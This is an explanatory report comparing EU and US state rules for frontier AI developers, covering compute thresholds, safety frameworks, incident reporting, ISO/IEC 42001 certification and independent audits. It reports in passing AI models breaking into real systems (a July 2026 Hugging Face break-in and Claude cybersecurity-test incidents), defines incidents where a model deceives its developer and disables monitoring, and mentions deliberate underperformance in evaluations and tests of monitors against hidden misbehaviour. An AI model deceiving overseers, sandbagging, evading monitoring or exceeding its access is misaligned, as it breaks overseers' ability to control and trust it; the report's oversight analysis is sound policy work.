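| 1.2×10^26 FLOP, used only inside the company | Disputed | Safety framework, which must cover internal use in California and Illinois; summaries of internal-use risk assessments to the state in both, normally every three months; no release report before deployment |

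If the company's revenue were $400 million instead, its EU obligations would not change. Under the state laws, it would still have to produce release and incident reports, but it would not need the framework or the audit.

An open-weight release lets anyone download the model's weights. Below the systemic-risk threshold, the AI Act excuses open-source providers from preparing technical documentation and appointing a representative. To qualify for this exemption, the licence must let anyone use, modify and share the model without payment, so a "research only" licence does not qualify. Above the threshold, the European Commission applies the full duties even to open-source models. The state definitions depend on compute and revenue and do not distinguish between open and closed weights.

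### Models that never leave the company

In the EU, the hardest case is a model that a developer uses only internally. The AI Act covers general-purpose models that a provider places on the market, and a company that keeps a model to itself might seem not to do that. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments for and against applying the Act to such models.

The argument for coverage relies mainly on recital 97 in the Act's explanatory preamble. The recital treats a model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, for example when its engineers start using an in-house coding agent. It exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but says that systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant duties.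 The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accordingly limits the exemption to models without systemic risk.

But a recital can help interpret the Act's articles, not override them. The article on scope covers AI systems that a company puts into service, but mentions models only when a provider places them on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before market release, and the Act has a separate exemption for scientific research, the scope of which is disputed. Pistillo replies that if internal models are excluded, the Act could cover in-house systems built on weaker models but exempt those built on the strongest. This argument is persuasive for a model that writes a company's production code every day, but less so for one still being tested.

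Pistillo argues that the EU AI Act could reach an internal system run entirely outside Europe if the developer shares its output with staff in the EU who use it. A Canadian laboratory might meet that condition through a research office in Dublin, but not through one in Zurich alone, because Switzerland is outside the EU.

Whether the law covers models used only inside a company became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, cites OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. State law is clearer on internal use, because California expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage the catastrophic risk it poses.

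### What compute catches and what it misses

The main advantage of using compute as a trigger is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so a regulator can learn about a model before anyone can test it. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability but considers it the most suitable one at present, partly because companies can estimate it fairly easily.

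A fixed threshold becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper, because models well behind the frontier pass it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the EU threshold in the coming months. In July, Crowell & Moring put the number of models above 10^26 FLOP at only a handful, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

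Better training methods produce the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a developer could match the fictional 1.2×10^26 FLOP model with 6×10^25 FLOP after one year, which would put the new model outside the state laws. After four years it would need 7.5×10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold too. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, can also keep a model below the EU threshold, because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. Training compute also does not reflect the gains from letting a finished model reason for longer on each task.

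Raising the threshold would exclude the models that lag behind but let more of the efficient ones escape. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for providers to rebut the classification. The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the Act. It listed a review among its 2026 priorities, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed to a change. California's technology department recommends updates to the state's law each year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve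 as a Model* (2025).

Wrongly including a model is easier to correct than wrongly leaving one out, because a provider has every reason to contest a needless classification but no reason to come forward with a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. This favours a low threshold with a workable way to contest classification, although the AI Office would have more notices to read.

The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* lists the factors it weighs, such as the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Designation can cover an efficient model that the threshold misses, but someone must first notice the model. The Trump administration's voluntary scheme for frontier models also relies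 on an official's judgement, since the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers.

Capability tests would measure the danger more directly, but they come late, because nobody can test a model until it has been trained. The law would also need to settle which tests count and who runs them. A developer whose model underperforms in testing could escape duties altogether. Tests therefore work better for deciding whether a model stays in a category than for deciding which developers to watch in the first place.

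A trigger based on research spending would apply to the company, so it could cover a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, along with its internal models and its work on efficient training. It would also be harder to avoid by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. But a large company may spend heavily on research unrelated to frontier models, and accountants would have to decide which salaries and computing bills count as AI research. A small team that distilled a dangerous model cheaply would still fall below the threshold.

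## What developers must document and report

Developers covered by a law must put their safety practices in writing, and most later checks start from those documents. An auditor compares what the company does with the commitments in its safety framework, and a regulator may first learn of an accident from the company's report. The EU requires much more documentation than California, New York or Illinois, but developers must publish a larger share of the documents the states require.

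### Framework, risks and acceptance criteria in the EU

The most detailed instructions are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links it to four duties in the AI Act: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Under the Code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence that a developer complies with the AI Act.

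A signatory must first produce a safety framework, which its management must approve within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The framework sets out when the company will run extra tests during development, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards each level of risk calls for and who is responsible. It must also include a forecast of when a model will pass the highest risk tier that the company's existing models have reached. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

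At least once a year, the company must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has adhered to it. The adherence part must list every departure from the framework, with reasons. An auditor would ask for this assessment first, but the Code does not include it among the documents sent to the AI Office automatically, so the Office may have to request it.

Next, the developer identifies the systemic risks its model poses. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The developer must also search for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each harm could occur.

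The developer then sets its acceptance criteria. For the four compulsory risks, these must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present level. The developer adds a safety margin because testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability and users may find ways around the safeguards. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead.

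The Code does not set an acceptable level of risk. A risk estimate can be as loose as "moderate" or "critical", and two signatories can set different limits as long as each justifies its choice. The AI Office at least gets a written argument it can challenge.

### Evaluating, mitigating and securing the model

The evaluations must match the skill of the attackers in the developer's scenarios and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Independent external evaluators must also test the model. If the developer searches early but cannot find qualified evaluators, it must account for the additional uncertainty.

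The developer may also skip outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk, and have no known differences that would make it materially more dangerous. A model already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the full process, if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This exemption should matter little for frontier models, since few of them score below a model from mid-2025.

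Safeguards have to withstand people who try to defeat them. The Code's examples include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access only to vetted users at first. The developer must describe each safeguard's purpose and limitations.

The security rules require each developer to define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include at least insiders and a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own major hacking infrastructure. The developer must add any other attackers it expects, which for a leading laboratory would presumably include foreign intelligence services. It must also keep a register of every device and location that holds the model weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and run background checks on people who could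 reach them. A developer can substitute other measures if it explains how they achieve the same objectives. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

### The Model Report, and who sees it

Developers document all this work in a Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office should have by the time the model goes on the market. The Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it has an interim report and thinks the developer is acting in good faith. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

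The report must justify the decision to release the model and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It covers the evaluation results and how the testers obtained them, the safeguards, any available reports from outside evaluators, and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months. The developer must normally send an update every six months for its most capable models. It must also complete a new assessment before releasing a change that materially undermines the original justification.

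The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can form its own view of the results. If a model misbehaves in one run out of ten, there is about a 59% chance (0.9^5) that five random samples will all miss it. The Office would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. It can ask for more samples, and the developer must hand over any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but the developer decides which runs those are.

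The developer keeps more detailed records and gives them to the AI Office only on request. These include a full description of the model's architecture and the key decisions in its risk assessment. The developer keeps its technical documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and its incident records for at least five years.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Developers publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out details that are commercially sensitive or whose publication would weaken a safeguard. An outsider who relies on the summary may therefore fault a developer for apparently skipping a test that the full report describes, or credit it for a test that the full report shows to be weak.

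### What the three states require

In the American states, the framework itself is public. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to post a framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

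The other two laws copy most of this wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's law asks how it "approaches" them. New York's regulator therefore has a better argument against a framework that lacks detail. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses "approaches".

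When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. The report must give the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include all this in its usual model card. In Illinois, the summaries must be machine-readable to make the company's claims easier to verify.

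Illinois's law gives no separate start date for transparency reports, so from January 2027 a large developer would have to summarise assessments made under its framework, a year before the state requires it to have a framework. Most large developers will already have one for California.

In all three states, a large developer files summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models with the state but not the public, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state's Office of Emergency Services, while New York's regulator must agree to the change. Outsiders cannot obtain these summaries through public-records laws.

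None of the three laws has an equivalent of the EU's Model Report. State officials mostly read the same versions as the public, from which the company has removed trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. California officials have no set of random samples to check a summary against.

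### Incident definitions and deadlines

The four regimes differ most on accidents. The three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, but the EU's list is much broader.

| Regime | What the developer must report | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious incidents that its model led to, directly or indirectly | From learning of the model's involvement: 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
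| California | Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, in the 24-hour case |
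| New York | Same as California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred or having facts that support a reasonable belief that it did; 24 hours as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
| Illinois | Same as California | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |

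The state laws define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the laws, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

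If a thief copies a developer's weights and nobody is hurt, a signatory of the Code must tell the AI Office within five days. The three states do not require developers to report the theft alone, although the thief could then run the model without any safeguards. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also resembles the cyberattacks on the EU list, but state law would require a report of such a break-in only if it caused far greater harm or the model had deceived its own developer in the way the definition describes.

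The state definition covers deception more broadly than the Code does. If a model deceives its developer and switches off the monitoring, the developer may have to report it even if no harm has occurred yet. The Code's deadlines don't cover this unless it is a serious cybersecurity breach or leads to one of the other listed harms. Otherwise, a signatory would have to treat it as a near miss, which can require an updated Model Report but has no deadline in days.

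When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. A company in California could investigate a suspicious event for three weeks, conclude that it was an incident and argue that it "discovered" the incident only then. That argument is harder to make in New York and Illinois, where the 72 hours begin once the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred.

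A state incident report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies and a plain description. Under the Code, the first report also covers the chain of events, the victims and the developer's response. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of resolution. The states will publish only anonymised totals, starting with California's first annual report, due from January 2027.

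### Employees as a source of evidence

Every document described so far comes from the company under scrutiny. If a manager cancels a promised test or softens a result before it reaches the Model Report, the paperwork may still look consistent. Employees who worked on the test would know, and whistleblower laws make it safer for them to report it.

California law gives special protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the state's frontier AI law. That law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so an evaluator who reports a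 skipped test can be protected even if the model is harmless.

A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates, and directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except that a person accused in a report does not see it. If the company punishes a covered employee, the employee need only show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

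The definition leaves out many people who could notice a problem, such as an engineer who trains models but has no safety duties. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees who report violations, but SB 53 does not require the company to open its anonymous channel to them.

Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois's law also has whistleblower protections and confidential channels. An earlier text of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly followed California on who may report and to whom, but omitted the rule that shifts the burden of proof. New York dropped its whistleblower protections during negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. In the EU, the Code mentions non-retaliation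 only as one example of a healthy risk culture, so staff there depend on the EU whistleblower directive and the national laws that implement it.

Tips from staff can help investigators find the right records, but regulators can't count on receiving them. When a company's employees report nothing, it may be because nothing is wrong or because no one wants to risk their career.

### What makes a commitment checkable

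The wording of one of the Code's security commitments makes it easier for a reviewer to check. Signatories promise to limit access to unreleased weights to the people and software that require it, to enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and to check the permissions at least every six months. A reviewer can ask for records of the last two permission checks and try to log in with only a password. If the checks took place nine months apart, the company missed its deadline. The commitment is still weak in places, since the company decides who "requires" access and no named person has to sign the access list.

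Another measure in the same appendix is much harder to check. It calls for regular security reviews by outsiders "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks", if the company's own expertise is inadequate. A developer could therefore justify having no outside reviews by claiming that it has enough expertise. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. A reviewer could therefore compare the company with its rivals, but the comparison would be little help if none of them did enough.

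A checkable commitment might read: "Every June, an outside firm will try to steal our model weights. The head of security will give the firm's report to the board by 31 July. We will not release a new model until we have closed every route to the weights that the firm found." This specifies a test, a date, a responsible person and a threshold for action. Companies have a good reason not to write such a commitment, because it could delay a lucrative launch.

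### Vague promises and false statements

Critics of disclosure laws worry that they encourage developers to make vague promises. Under all three state laws, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty, so each precise promise adds to its legal exposure. Higher penalties would strengthen the incentive to be vague. A cautious lawyer would replace the sentence about June with "we conduct external security testing as appropriate".

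A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 found that the bill sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could meet the requirement to address outside assessors by explaining that it does not use them.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the California law on a four-level scale against ten principles, including safety, accountability and data stewardship, and found only partial or vague alignment. The scores measure the text of the law, so they don't show whether developers have kept their promises or written better frameworks than the law requires.

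The main reply is that developers can be held liable for lying in what they publish. In all three states, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its own framework. Suppose a company promises only "appropriate" testing in its framework, but states in its transparency report that its latest model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. If the company's own tests found the opposite, the framework's vagueness is no defence. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

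Supporters also see disclosure as a first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. A company that weakens a published promise must publish its reasons within 30 days, which adds to that evidence.

The reply is convincing for statements of fact but much weaker for promises. A prosecutor can check "the model failed this test" against the test log, but would struggle to prove that "we test as appropriate" is false. Even a factual lie may stay hidden if the company doesn't share the log, so the ban works best where employees or auditors can see it. The EU gives companies less reason to be vague, since a signatory has to justify its criteria to the AI Office and keep its framework state of the art. A thin framework can therefore be a breach in itself, though the Office needs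 the staff and expertise to recognise one.

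## Certifying the management system

Frontier developers can already get a certificate confirming that they meet ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and processes through which a company directs its work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all advertise this certification. The certificate covers a company's procedures, unlike the EU's Model Reports, which deal with one model at a time.

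### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The company first decides which of its activities the system covers. *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged reprint of the standard, allows the scope to be one part of a larger organisation, and "top management" then means the people who run that part. A cloud division could therefore be certified without involving the directors of the company's research laboratory.

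Top management must adopt an AI policy, provide the resources and give someone the authority to keep the management system in line with the standard. The company then sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It assesses each risk's consequences for itself, individuals and societies, along with its likelihood where applicable, and compares the result with the criteria. In a separate impact assessment, the company examines how an AI system could affect people and societies, including through foreseeable misuse.

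Next, the company chooses its controls and compares them with the 38 in the standard's Annex A, which include controls for data quality, event logs and a channel for staff to report concerns. In a statement of applicability, it lists the controls it needs and justifies what it has included and left out. A designated manager must approve the plan for treating the risks and accept any remaining risk. At planned intervals, the company conducts internal audits and top management reviews the system. When the company finds it has broken a requirement, it must correct the failure, look for the cause and check whether the same thing has happened elsewhere.

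The company makes most of the hard decisions itself. The control on testing requires it to define its tests and the criteria for using them, but doesn't name a test or a pass mark. Annex B gives fuller guidance. It suggests, for example, that a company set acceptable error rates and decide who must approve a release, but the company can depart from this guidance without giving reasons in its statement of applicability. The company also chooses how long a "planned interval" is. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page says that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". The EU's Code of Practice is more prescriptive because it names dangers that every signatory must consider.

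### The chain of accreditation

A customer who does not know the firm that issued a certificate can check who accredited that firm. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which replaced the IAF and ILAC on 1 January 2026, is at the top of the accreditation system. According to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026), the new organisation runs a single recognition arrangement, under which accreditation bodies evaluate one another against the standard ISO/IEC 17011. ANAB expects the old IAF and ILAC marks to remain in use until at least January 2029, according to its *Global Accreditation Cooperation* page.

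ANAB, one of the accreditation bodies in the United States, and UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, assess certification bodies. Certification bodies must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for auditing management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. According to its contents list (ISO/IEC, 2025), ISO/IEC 42006 covers conflicts of interest, auditors' competence, audit time and the suspension of certificates. The standard came out in July 2025, after Google Cloud, Anthropic and Microsoft 365 Copilot had obtained their first certificates, so the auditors for those certificates did not have the final AI-specific rules.

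Each layer of this chain checks the competence or procedures of the one below, and nobody in it has to test a model.

UKAS sums up the cross-border principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". A bank in London can rely on a certificate from an ANAB-accredited American firm without paying for a second audit. A local accreditation still seems to help sales, though. BSI, a British certification body, was already accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by UKAS and its Dutch counterpart, but it also obtained ANAB's accreditation in March 2026, saying this would give the US market confidence (BSI, 2026).

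The arrangement lets a company use the same certificate with different customers, but regulators don't have to accept it as proof of compliance with an AI law. In the EU, the certificate gives no presumption of conformity, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a certified company will have done much of the work that the European standards require.

### One certification from audit to renewal

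An initial audit under ISO/IEC 17021-1 has two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the scope, the risk assessments, the statement of applicability and the internal audit results, and judge whether the company is ready for stage two. In stage two, they check whether staff follow the documents. They might pick three recent releases and ask for the impact assessment and the sign-off for each. The company must correct any serious failure before it can receive the certificate, and someone outside the audit team decides whether to grant it.

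Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). A surveillance audit is shorter than the initial audit and samples only part of the system. Before a certificate expires, auditors examine the whole system again.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, received its certificate in March 2025. The auditor returned a year later and found no failures and nothing to improve, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* describes the visit as a surveillance audit, which fits the usual three-year cycle better than Help Net Security's description of it as a recertification. On that cycle, the certificate would be due for renewal in March 2028.

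Between the two visits, Microsoft made GPT-5 the product's default model, offered Anthropic's Claude models as an option, and brought another product, Copilot Studio, under the same management system. The clean result is evidence that Microsoft's procedures kept up with these changes, but it isn't evidence that the auditor examined what GPT-5 or Claude can do, since the standard doesn't require that.

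### What the developers' certificates cover

A certificate applies only within its stated scope. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page gives the broadest scope of the four companies, and Google Cloud lists specific products. Anthropic (2025) refers only to "our AI management system" in its announcement. The list of services covered by Microsoft's certification had grown to eight by 2026, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem*.

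| Company | Certification body and date | Stated scope | Outside the scope, or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Schellman, accredited by ANAB; announced 13 January 2025 | Its AI management system; Anthropic also lists the certificate on a help page for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API | Unclear for consumer products, research and unreleased models |
| OpenAI | Not named on its page, which gives no date | Consumer and business AI products and models, with OpenAI as "AI producer and AI provider" | Unclear for research models that no product uses; OpenAI's own use of AI appears to fall outside |
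| Google Cloud | Not named on its page; announced December 2024 | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Other Google products; the list does not mention Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models |
| Microsoft | Mastermind, accredited by the International Accreditation Service, for two of the services in 2025 | Separate services, including Azure AI Foundry Models, Security Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot | Customers' own set-ups, and training that suppliers such as OpenAI carry out |

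Product lists suit customers, who want to know about the service they are buying, but are less useful to anyone worried about what happens before a model goes on sale. OpenAI's scope does include "models", but its wording also depends on the company's role. ISO/IEC 42001 distinguishes producers, who develop and test AI, from customers, who use it. When OpenAI's engineers use an in-house agent, the company is arguably acting as a user, a role that the scope statement omits. An auditor could therefore have grounds to skip a system like the research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

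Microsoft hosts models that other companies trained, and it reviews those suppliers' security and privacy before adding their models to Copilot. Its certificate can support the claim that it chose and runs the models carefully, but provides little evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic built them.

Outsiders can more easily confirm that a certificate exists than find out what it covers. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* lets anyone search by company and standard, and Google refers readers to an international database. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) explains what ISO/IEC 42001 is but doesn't give the scope of Anthropic's certificate. In July 2026, the table in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) showed which security and privacy audits applied to each product but had no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

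### When a certified developer releases a dangerous model

Suppose a certified developer releases a model, and outside researchers discover a month later that it gives novices real help making a biological weapon. Whether the developer violated ISO/IEC 42001 depends mainly on what it did before the launch.

A missing impact assessment would be the clearest breach. Clause 8.4 requires assessments at planned intervals or when a company proposes significant changes, and clause 6.1.4 extends them to foreseeable misuse. An auditor could establish in minutes that no assessment covered the new model. A developer that ignored its own release criteria would be in nearly as clear a breach. Control A.6.2.5 requires the company to make sure that a system meets the appropriate requirements before deployment. Launching a model that had failed a biology test would probably breach this control if the company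 had made passing the test a condition of release and had not excluded the control in its statement of applicability.

Suppose the developer did assess misuse and run a biology test, but the test was too weak to reveal the danger. Control A.6.2.4 requires the developer to define its testing measures but sets no standard for their quality. The auditor could cite clause 7.2, which requires competent staff, but would need to know enough biology to argue that the testers lacked the skill.

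Or suppose the test detected the danger, but the company's criteria classed it as acceptable because a rival already sold a similar model. A designated manager accepted the remaining risk, as clause 6.1.3 requires. An auditor might still object that the company had not properly considered the consequences for society. But if the company documented a reasoned assessment, it has probably met the standard while releasing a dangerous model.

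A developer can keep its certificate even after a proven breach. Clause 10.2 requires it to correct the breach, which it can do by withdrawing the model, tracing the failure to a skipped review and changing its release procedure. The certification body can carry out a special audit and suspend, withdraw or narrow the certificate. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, however, suspension is mainly for systems that fail seriously or persistently, and one bad release followed by a prompt repair might not qualify. If the model came from a research programme outside the certificate's scope, the auditor may have no breach to record.

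### Is the certificate worth having?

A hospital or a bank cannot send its own auditors to every software supplier, but a certificate from an accredited firm lets many buyers use the results of one audit. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* says customers can use Microsoft's certificate when they seek their own, although they still need an assessor for their own controls. BSI, which sells certification, reports that 26% of organisations are taking steps to align with the standard, but aligning with a standard requires less than passing an audit.

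Certification also produces evidence that other checkers can use. A certified developer must have written down its risk criteria and obtained approval for the risk that remains. A regulator investigating a bad release could ask for those records, and would find it harder to investigate a company that made its decisions in conversation. Annual audits also give the company a reason to keep the records up to date.

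The main objection is that a company can run a sound process and still reach a bad outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a certificate does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. Companies' announcements can give a different impression. In *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, Manfra (2024) wrote that the certificate assures customers that Google's AI services "meet the industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations". By contrast, EY CertifyPoint (2026) states on a comparable certificate it issued to Google, for the quality-management standard ISO 9001, that the audit relied on samples and that the certificate does not express "any form of assurance on the performance" of the company.

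Critics also object that the client pays the auditor. EY CertifyPoint carries out its surveillance audits under an agreement with Google, and a developer unhappy with a strict certification body can switch to another. Conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing accreditation reduce the pressure to be lenient, but accreditation bodies also collect fees from the firms they assess. A developer could answer part of the objection by publishing its audit report, statement of applicability and risk criteria, so that outsiders could see what the auditor had accepted. Microsoft already makes the audit report for 365 Copilot available through its customer portal.

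It is too early to tell whether certification makes AI developers safer. *LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. Experience with ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security, would be an imperfect guide, because careful companies are more likely to seek certification, so fewer security breaches at certified companies would not prove that certification helped. Comparing certified and uncertified developers is even harder in frontier AI, because there are few developers and the worst harms are rare.

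## Independent audits of safety practices

An auditor of safety practices checks whether a developer keeps the commitments in its safety framework and whether those commitments are enough to control the risk. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish either. Illinois will not require outside audits until 2028, so for now outside auditors mostly work on terms they negotiate with each developer.

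### How an audit proceeds

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to monitor every session in which its staff use an unreleased model as an agent, and to have a safety engineer examine each alert within two working days. To check this, an auditor would first agree with the company on which models, teams and months to examine. Brundage and colleagues want audits as a whole to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, weak information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A single audit can cover one of these if other audits cover the rest.

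An audit can miss problems if its scope is too narrow. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that much of the risk depends on the controls around a model.

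The criteria for adherence come from the framework's own wording, and those for adequacy come from an outside standard, such as a regulation or industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures instead of confirming the company's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state its safety claims and the evaluator try to verify or falsify each one. For example, a single late timestamp would falsify the claim "we examined every alert within two days". To test the claim "our monitor would catch a model that hides its actions", the auditor would have to stage hidden misbehaviour and see whether an alert appears. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in roughly this way.

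The auditor needs access to the alert procedure, the logs, the model and the staff. The auditor can compare the procedure with the logs to check whether the developer handled alerts as required. Interviews with engineers can reveal what neither the procedure nor the logs contain. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said of such interviews in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), "They tell you what you're missing." For example, an engineer might mention that one team runs its agents on a cluster the monitor doesn't reach.

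Auditors cannot read every log, so they check a sample. The list they draw from may be incomplete, and even a large random sample cannot include logs missing from that list.

Anthropic found a gap in its own records while preparing them for an outside organization, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and had disclosed three. In August, it was assembling transcripts to share with METR, which had not yet drawn any conclusions, when it found a set that the search had missed. This set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

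After the auditor writes up the findings, the company can correct factual errors, but it can also press for a softer conclusion. METR (2026) dealt with this openly when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It published its original review alongside a version updated for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, listed the differences in an appendix, and told readers to rely on the original.

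The last steps are redaction and publication. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted copy to the public. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that a thief could use, but it is harder to defend when the finding is that the company broke a promise, because customers may still be relying on that promise.

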